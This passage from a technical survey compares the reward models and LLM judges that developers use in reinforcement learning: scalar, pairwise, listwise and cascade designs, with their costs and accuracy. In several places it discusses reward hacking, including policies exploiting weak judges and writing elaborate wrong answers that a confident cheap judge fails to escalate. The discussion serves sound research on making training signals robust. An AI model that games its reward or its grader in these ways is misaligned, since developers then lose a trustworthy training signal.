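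Other Chinese developers chose differently in 2025. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes a reward model that gives each answer a scalar score when there is no reference answer. Zhipu AI's report on GLM-4.5 describes combining scores from a reward model trained on human preferences with rubric-based scores from another model. ByteDance's report on Seed1.5-Thinking describes a generative judge that compares two answers, with its probability of answering "yes" used as the reward. The researchers wanted the reward to depend on real differences between answers, and found that this method made training more stable.

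| Model | Judge | Format and pairing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Scalar, 6 billion parameters | One answer at a time | Small judge saves compute and avoids unstable training |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Generative, 235 billion | Pairs in a ring, 16 answers | All pairs too expensive; generative judge reduces reward hacking |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (Yang and colleagues) | Generative, 235 billion | All pairs, 16 answers | Quality of the training signal |
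| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Generative, 235 billion | Pairs, selection not given, 16 answers in the main stage | Principles let developers steer behaviour |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Generative, 550 billion | Pairs, selection not given | Strong policies exploit weak judges |
| *Motif 3*, office work | Generative | Fixed reference, both orders | Programs can't reliably assess documents |
| *Motif 3*, Korean chat | Generative | One answer at a time, with a rubric | None for the format |
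| Kimi K2 (Nain) | The model itself | Pairs, with rubrics | Scalable feedback |
| DeepSeek-V4 (Kili Technology) | Generative | Not given | Less human labelling |
| Qwen3 | Scalar | One answer at a time | Covers questions without a reference answer |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | Generative | Pairs | Focus on real differences; more stable training |

### Do budgets push laboratories toward weaker formats?

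None of these developers says it replaced comparisons with scores because comparisons cost too much. Nano's ring comes closest, since without it the researchers would have needed 7.5 times as many comparisons. But they kept a large judge that reads two answers together, so cost affected the number of comparisons more than the format.

The trend toward larger and generative judges counts against the claim. InstructGPT's largest policy had 29 times as many parameters as its judge, whereas Nano's judge used seven times as many parameters per token as its policy. NVIDIA then moved to an even larger judge, and DeepSeek reportedly moved from scalar to generative judging. Compute became cheaper over these years, so budgets may still matter, but the trend suggests that developers spent some of the savings on better judges.

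Pointwise judging remains common, but there are several explanations besides cost.

**The algorithm needs a number for each answer.** A pointwise judge supplies that number directly, which makes scoring convenient, but it is also easy to get one from comparisons. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores from all of an answer's comparisons. Using PPO was a stronger reason than convenience to score each answer alone.

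**Many tasks have a correct answer.** Reinforcement learning with checkable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). If a test can show that a program works, comparing it with another program adds little. Most of the 21 kinds of task in Super's main stage, such as math, code and puzzles, don't obviously need comparisons. So counting training tasks would make pointwise rewards look dominant even if every laboratory compared answers wherever quality was a matter of judgment.

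**Some rewards need an absolute standard.** Motif's teacher for answering difficult questions received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partly correct one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers can use these values to set how much worse a wrong answer is than declining to answer, which they couldn't do with a ranking because it gives only the order.

The code-repair training by Yang and colleagues also depended on an absolute standard. A 120-billion-parameter judge scored repairs that had no runnable tests, and the researchers ignored any prompt where no repair scored above 0.5, because such prompts made training less stable. Comparing the repairs with each other would have identified a best one even when all of them were wrong.

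**Rubrics suit both scoring and comparison.** A judge can easily check one answer against a list of faults, as Motif's did. Kimi K2's critic used rubrics to compare pairs, and Ultra's judge compared answers under written principles. Using a rubric therefore doesn't by itself explain why a developer scores answers separately.

Slow judging can also lead developers to reorganise training while keeping the same feedback format. Motif divided 13 kinds of task among six training runs, partly because some checks took much longer than others. Yang and colleagues grouped tasks for training when their answers were similar in length and verification time. Such grouping keeps slow judging from delaying the faster tasks.

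### Laboratories that disclose little

The evidence comes mostly from developers that publish their models' weights, and NVIDIA accounts for much of it. NVIDIA's Super and Ultra build on Nano's method, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 reuses Nano's preference data and scoring rules. These four models, whose judges compare responses, therefore reflect something closer to one decision that NVIDIA has kept refining than to four independent ones.

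NVIDIA makes the GPUs that other laboratories have to buy or rent, so its budget may be a poor guide to theirs. Even NVIDIA found comparing all pairs of responses too expensive for Nano, which suggests that cost would limit a smaller developer more. But a smaller developer may also use short training stages or small groups, or rent a judge by the call, and any of these would change the cost of judging.

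The leading American laboratories disclose less. OpenAI withheld the training method from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In its 2022 work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic had one model compare pairs of answers and used those preferences to train another, which scored single answers during reinforcement learning. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3, a family of small open models, mentions averaged reward models trained on human feedback, and rewards from running code and checking math answers.

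Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 researchers had tried PPO but chose a method that learns directly from preference pairs, because it needed less compute for large models and performed better. This removed the judge from the preference-learning step, although a reward model still picked the best of several sampled answers for the model to imitate. A developer under pressure to save compute can therefore do less online reinforcement learning instead of switching to a feedback format that takes less compute to judge.

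These documents are too old, or describe models too small, to establish how these companies train their current flagship models. Outsiders see only the finished policy, so a closed laboratory could be comparing every pair with its best model, or using a small scalar judge distilled from such a model, without their knowing. Published reports also leave out most failed experiments. A laboratory might never mention that it tried comparing all pairs, found the improvement too small to justify the extra computation, and returned to scoring.

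## Can training keep the quality of comparison at the price of scoring?

NVIDIA's ring saved compute by leaving out comparisons. Developers can also train a judge on comparisons and then have it score, use the strong judge only for difficult cases, get more information from each call, or avoid processing the same text twice. Researchers have tried some of these methods in online training. For the others, the evidence comes from fixed sets of answers, which can't show what a policy will learn to exploit.

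| Remedy | Measured saving | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Train a judge on pairs, then score answers one at a time | 8 calls per group instead of 32 | Online training, on questions with known answers |
| Send only unfamiliar pairs to a strong judge | 82% of the strong judge's calls | Online training, on chat |
| Send only low-confidence verdicts to a strong judge | 24% to 73% of the strong judge's fees | Fixed tests |
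| Use the average of the judge's possible scores | Fewer ties without extra calls | Fixed tests |
| Average several scores from a cheaper judge | About three quarters of the larger judge's fee | Fixed tests, and one training run |
| Rank the whole group in one call | 1 call per group | Online training, without a pairwise judge to compare |
| Cache the shared parts of prompts | 50% to 90% off the price of cached text | Evaluation traffic |

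### Learning from pairs, scoring alone

IRPM, the method of Song and colleagues, uses pairs in which people marked the better answer to train a generative judge that scores one answer at a time. For each pair:

1. The judge writes four critiques of the preferred answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score.
2. The software averages the scores for each answer.
3. A critique of the preferred answer earns +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the preferred answer's average, and −1 otherwise. If people found one answer much better, the score has to clear the other average by more than a point.
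4. GRPO compares the rewards within each set of four critiques and updates the judge.

Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 4, and the rejected one gets 8, 6, 5 and 3. The averages are 6.5 and 5.5. The preferred answer's 4 is below the rejected answer's average, and the rejected answer's 8 is above the preferred answer's average, so the update makes critiques like the two that gave those scores less likely.

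The researchers also trained a pairwise judge and a scalar model on the same 21,000 pairs. All three models had 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 77.1% for IRPM, 77.7% for the pairwise judge and 71.6% for the scalar model. JudgeBench is a set of difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, math and code. The pairwise judge was 4.7 points ahead of IRPM on RM-Bench but 3.5 points behind on JudgeBench.

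Averaging eight scores per answer raised IRPM's accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of the best pairwise judge in the comparison. But scoring a group of eight answers this way takes 64 calls, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once.

The more important test was in online training, where Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on general knowledge and reasoning questions, changing only the judge between runs. Training with IRPM raised the policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, from 47.9% to 54.0%. That was better than training with the pairwise judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, which made 32 calls per question while IRPM made 8. With four scores per answer, IRPM reached 56.6% and also beat RM-R1, another pairwise judge, but it then needed 32 calls too.

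Using IRPM instead of RM-R1 cut judging from 560 to 210 seconds per training step, probably with one score per answer. Training IRPM took 22 hours longer than training the pairwise judge, but training the policy then took 61 hours less. At 350 seconds saved per step, the extra judge training is recovered after about 230 steps. The saving grows with larger groups.

This is good evidence that a pointwise judge can be enough, because the test had known answers and the policy couldn't raise its score by fooling a grader. But the judges were trained on different data, so the format may not explain the result. The experiment also didn't cover chat and fiction, which lack such answers and are where all-pairs comparison had its largest leads.

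A scalar model can learn much of stronger judges' ability to predict which answers people prefer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter scalar model trained on preference pairs that people and language models helped label. It predicted human votes on chat answers better than the language models' combined verdicts did (79.8% against 75.7%). The language models did better on JudgeBench and another test of correctness. This fits the training runs by Aggarwal and colleagues, in which a Skywork judge helped more on one chat test than on math.

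### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also keep comparing all pairs but use a small model for most of them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads two answers and, without writing any text, returns an estimated reward difference and an uncertainty. During policy training:

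1. The small model compares every pair in both orders and averages the results.
2. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the software uses the small model's reward difference.
3. Otherwise DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, reads the pair and prefers one answer or declares a tie. The software turns a preference into a large reward difference and a tie into zero.
4. Each answer's advantage is the average of its reward differences from the other answers in its group.

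The uncertainty in step 2 measures how far a pair is from the small model's training data, not how close the two answers are in quality. If two familiar answers are about equally good, the small model gives a difference near zero, and asking a stronger judge would add little. With an unfamiliar pair, it is more likely that the small model is wrong and DeepSeek-R1 is right.

On RM-Bench, the small model was 68.0% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 was 88.1% accurate. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. The uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, so for the same judging time the lead over random selection is about 3.4 points instead of 4.8.

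The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 chat prompts, with four answers per prompt. The table shows its win rates on Arena-Hard and its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard, uncertain pairs | Arena-Hard, random pairs | AlpacaEval, uncertain pairs | AlpacaEval, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5 | 24.5 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
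| None | 28.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| 6–7% | 28.9 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.7 |
| 9% | 28.9 | 27.7 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 | 26.5 | 26.0 |

At 18%, the strong judge, DeepSeek-R1, compared about 1.1 pairs of answers per prompt. This took fewer calls than the four it would need to score all four answers separately.

The gains are small, though, and the small model alone accounts for 3.6 of the 5.3 points gained on Arena-Hard. Sending a few random pairs to the better judge seems to have made the policy worse, which suggests that chance moves these scores by a point or more. The policy may also have got worse because step 3 treats every preference from DeepSeek-R1 as nearly certain, which exaggerates small differences. Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so the experiment can't show how much of the full benefit the method keeps.

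### What a cascade costs

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a simpler trigger, the cheap judge's own confidence. JEV is a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. If the larger probability reaches a threshold, the software accepts the verdict. If not, it escalates the pair to a stronger judge, here GPT-6 Astra, whose verdict is final. This arrangement is called a cascade, and its expected cost per pair is

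*c* + *p* · *C*

where *c* is the cost of the cheap judge, *C* is the cost of the strong judge and *p* is the share of pairs escalated. The cascade costs less than the strong judge alone as long as *c* is below (1 − *p*)*C*.

JEV charged $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 $12.18, so JEV cost 0.36% as much. Suppose JEV judges each pair in both orders and escalates 31.5% of them. The expected cost per 1,000 pairs is then

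$0.088 + 0.315 × $12.18 = $3.92

or 32% of GPT-6's fee. In the researchers' test with that escalation rate, the actual figure was 41%. The harder benchmark had more escalations, and its pairs also cost GPT-6 more to judge.

| Pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
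| Two new sets of correctness pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade was at most a point below GPT-6 in all three rows, and it saved the least where the strong judge was most needed.

JEV came within three points of GPT-6 on ordinary preferences, on checking answers against supplied evidence and on matching final answers to a reference. It fell behind when a judge had to work something out, by 13 points on code, 14 on math and 28 on logic puzzles. When the worse answer was written more elaborately, JEV was 76.6% accurate and GPT-6 was 90.1%.

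On easy material, the relevant comparison is between a cascade and the cheap judge alone. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested whether retrieved documents support a claim. A cascade cost 61 times as much as JEV, the cheap judge, and was 0.8 points more accurate, with an interval from −3.4 to +4.9. The cascade also approved fewer unsupported claims (19.2% versus 23.2%), though the evidence for that difference was borderline.

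A cascade also saves more money than time. When Li and colleagues ran theirs live, the median verdict took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. But an escalated pair has to go through both judges, and the 95th-percentile time was 4.26 seconds, only slightly below GPT-6's 4.49. A synchronous training step can't finish until the slowest verdicts arrive, so the cascade would shorten it mainly if the strong judge's server were too busy to run all its calls at once.

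### When the cheap judge is confidently wrong

The cascade's error rate has two parts:

P(accepted and cheap judge wrong) + P(escalated and strong judge wrong)

A better strong judge can reduce only the second part. If the software accepts 70% of verdicts and 2% of those are wrong, 1.4% of all pairs get a wrong verdict that never reaches the strong judge. If 8% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, that share rises to 5.6%.

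JEV's confident verdicts on RM-Bench show a change of about that size. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade was only one point less accurate than GPT-6 on the misleading pairs, partly because GPT-6 also got some of them wrong. The cascade needed a threshold of 0.99 to match GPT-6, which meant escalating 76% of the pairs.

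In another test, the judges had to detect false statements in general answers without a reference to check against. JEV was 53.5% accurate, with an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence didn't help identify which verdicts were wrong. Escalating to GPT-5.4 wouldn't have helped much, since that model was only 56.0% accurate.

Li and colleagues didn't train a policy, and training could make confident errors more common. A policy that earns reward for elaborate wrong answers will write more of them, and the software won't escalate them as long as JEV stays confident. A cascade could therefore lead to overoptimization even if its strong judge is excellent. The uncertainty measure of Xu and colleagues might detect some of the change, because it rises when answers become unfamiliar. It probably wouldn't detect a bias towards long answers that the small model had learned from its training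 data.

The threshold must also be chosen carefully. When Li and colleagues used about 100 labelled pairs to pick the cheapest threshold with an estimated loss of at most two points, the true loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of their simulations. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced this to about 5%. In online training, a developer would have to repeat the check on recent rollouts, including some on which the cheap judge was confident.

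Even a well-chosen threshold can't fix mistakes that both judges make, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found many of these. On six of eight datasets, a cascade matched the best language model judge at 10% to 59% of its cost, but on the other two it saved essentially nothing. Shared errors help explain the savings, because skipping the expensive judge does little harm if it would have repeated the cheap judge's mistake. On JudgeBench, the two judges shared fewer errors, and GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 mistakes.

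### Getting more from each call

Suppose a judge scores two answers. It gives the first an 8 with 60% probability and a 7 with 40%, and the second an 8 with 60% and a 9 with 40%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.6 and 8.4, so the second answer ranks higher. Calculating these averages takes no extra calls to the judge, though the developer needs access to its output probabilities.

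*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that the average was more accurate than the top choice in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, formats and tests. Averaging worked best without written reasoning, because a judge that has written out its reasoning usually puts nearly all the probability on one score. Skipping the reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's average scores on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%.

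Judging would also take much less compute if the judge skipped the reasoning, but policies trained with non-reasoning judges collapsed in the runs by Liu and colleagues. The closest use of this idea in training is ByteDance's reward for Seed1.5-Thinking, which is the probability that the judge answers "yes".

For a judge that does reason, a developer can sample several critiques and average their scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, where a judge has to give the best of four answers the highest score. They also added one sentence to the judge's instructions with criteria for the type of task being judged, such as valid steps and a correct final answer in math.

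| Judge | Scores per answer | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

With eight scores and the added sentence, GPT-5.4 mini matched the larger model's eight-score average at about a quarter of the cost. The first three scores provided about 70% of the gain. Much of the gain came from breaking ties, which counted as errors. For GPT-5.4, ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of prompts. The cost estimates assume that the provider charges for the prompt only once when it returns several critiques.

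Lail and Markham also tried a cascade that replaced a smaller model's score with GPT-5.4's when the smaller model's eight scores varied a lot. One version reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the basic cost, worse than averaging the smaller model's scores (79.2% at 1.2 times). The variation barely predicted which judgments were wrong. Replacing individual scores can also put answers from the same group on different scales. If the stronger judge is a point stricter, an answer it rescores drops in the ranking for that reason alone. Rescoring the whole group would avoid this problem but cost more.

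A listwise judge ranks all the answers in one call. *RewardAnything* trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on about 4,000 ranked lists, with a larger penalty for swapping two very different answers than two similar ones. Splitting the lists into pairs for training reduced the judge's accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark from 81.9% to 73.2%. The judge trained on full lists scored 86.4% on RM-Bench, ahead of the 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 at 83.9%, though Song and colleagues list another 32-billion-parameter pairwise judge at 90.3%.

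The researchers also used the listwise judge as the only reward in a short training run with 2,000 safety prompts. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of a policy trained with a scalar Skywork model. The listwise judge had received written instructions on how to refuse requests, which probably helped. The experiment shows that one-call ranking can guide training, but not whether it works as well as comparing pairs, because there was no run with a pairwise judge.

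### Reusing computation

A server can reuse cached computation across judge prompts only up to the first token that differs. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* (2026) describes judge prompts that had the answer near the top and thousands of tokens of fixed criteria and examples below it, so the server could reuse almost nothing. Moving the fixed text to the top raised the cached share of prompt tokens from under 1% to about 70%. Cached tokens cost 50% to 90% less, and calls became 5% to 16% faster. The scores didn't change in Microsoft's checks, but each check covered only five to seven examples.

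These figures come from evaluation services, where a judge reads long instructions and short answers. In training, the answers are often longer than the instructions. Caching can still help if the prompt gives the instructions first, then the question, then the answers. For a group of eight answers of *L* tokens each, comparing every pair in both orders without caching requires processing 112*L* answer tokens. If the server processes each first answer once and reuses the result for all seven comparisons that begin with it, the total falls to 64*L*, which is still eight times as many as scoring requires.

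A pivot benefits more. If it always comes first, the server processes it and each of the other seven answers once, for a total of 8*L*. Pointwise scoring processes the same amount of answer text but requires one more verdict. This doesn't fix the pivot's other weaknesses.

Developers can also have a judge apply several criteria in one call. Microsoft did this with five or six rubrics, which cut input tokens by 61% to 71% and time by 36% to 46% compared with a separate call for each. When Shen and colleagues did the same with pairwise comparisons in their training runs, the policy scored less than a point lower.
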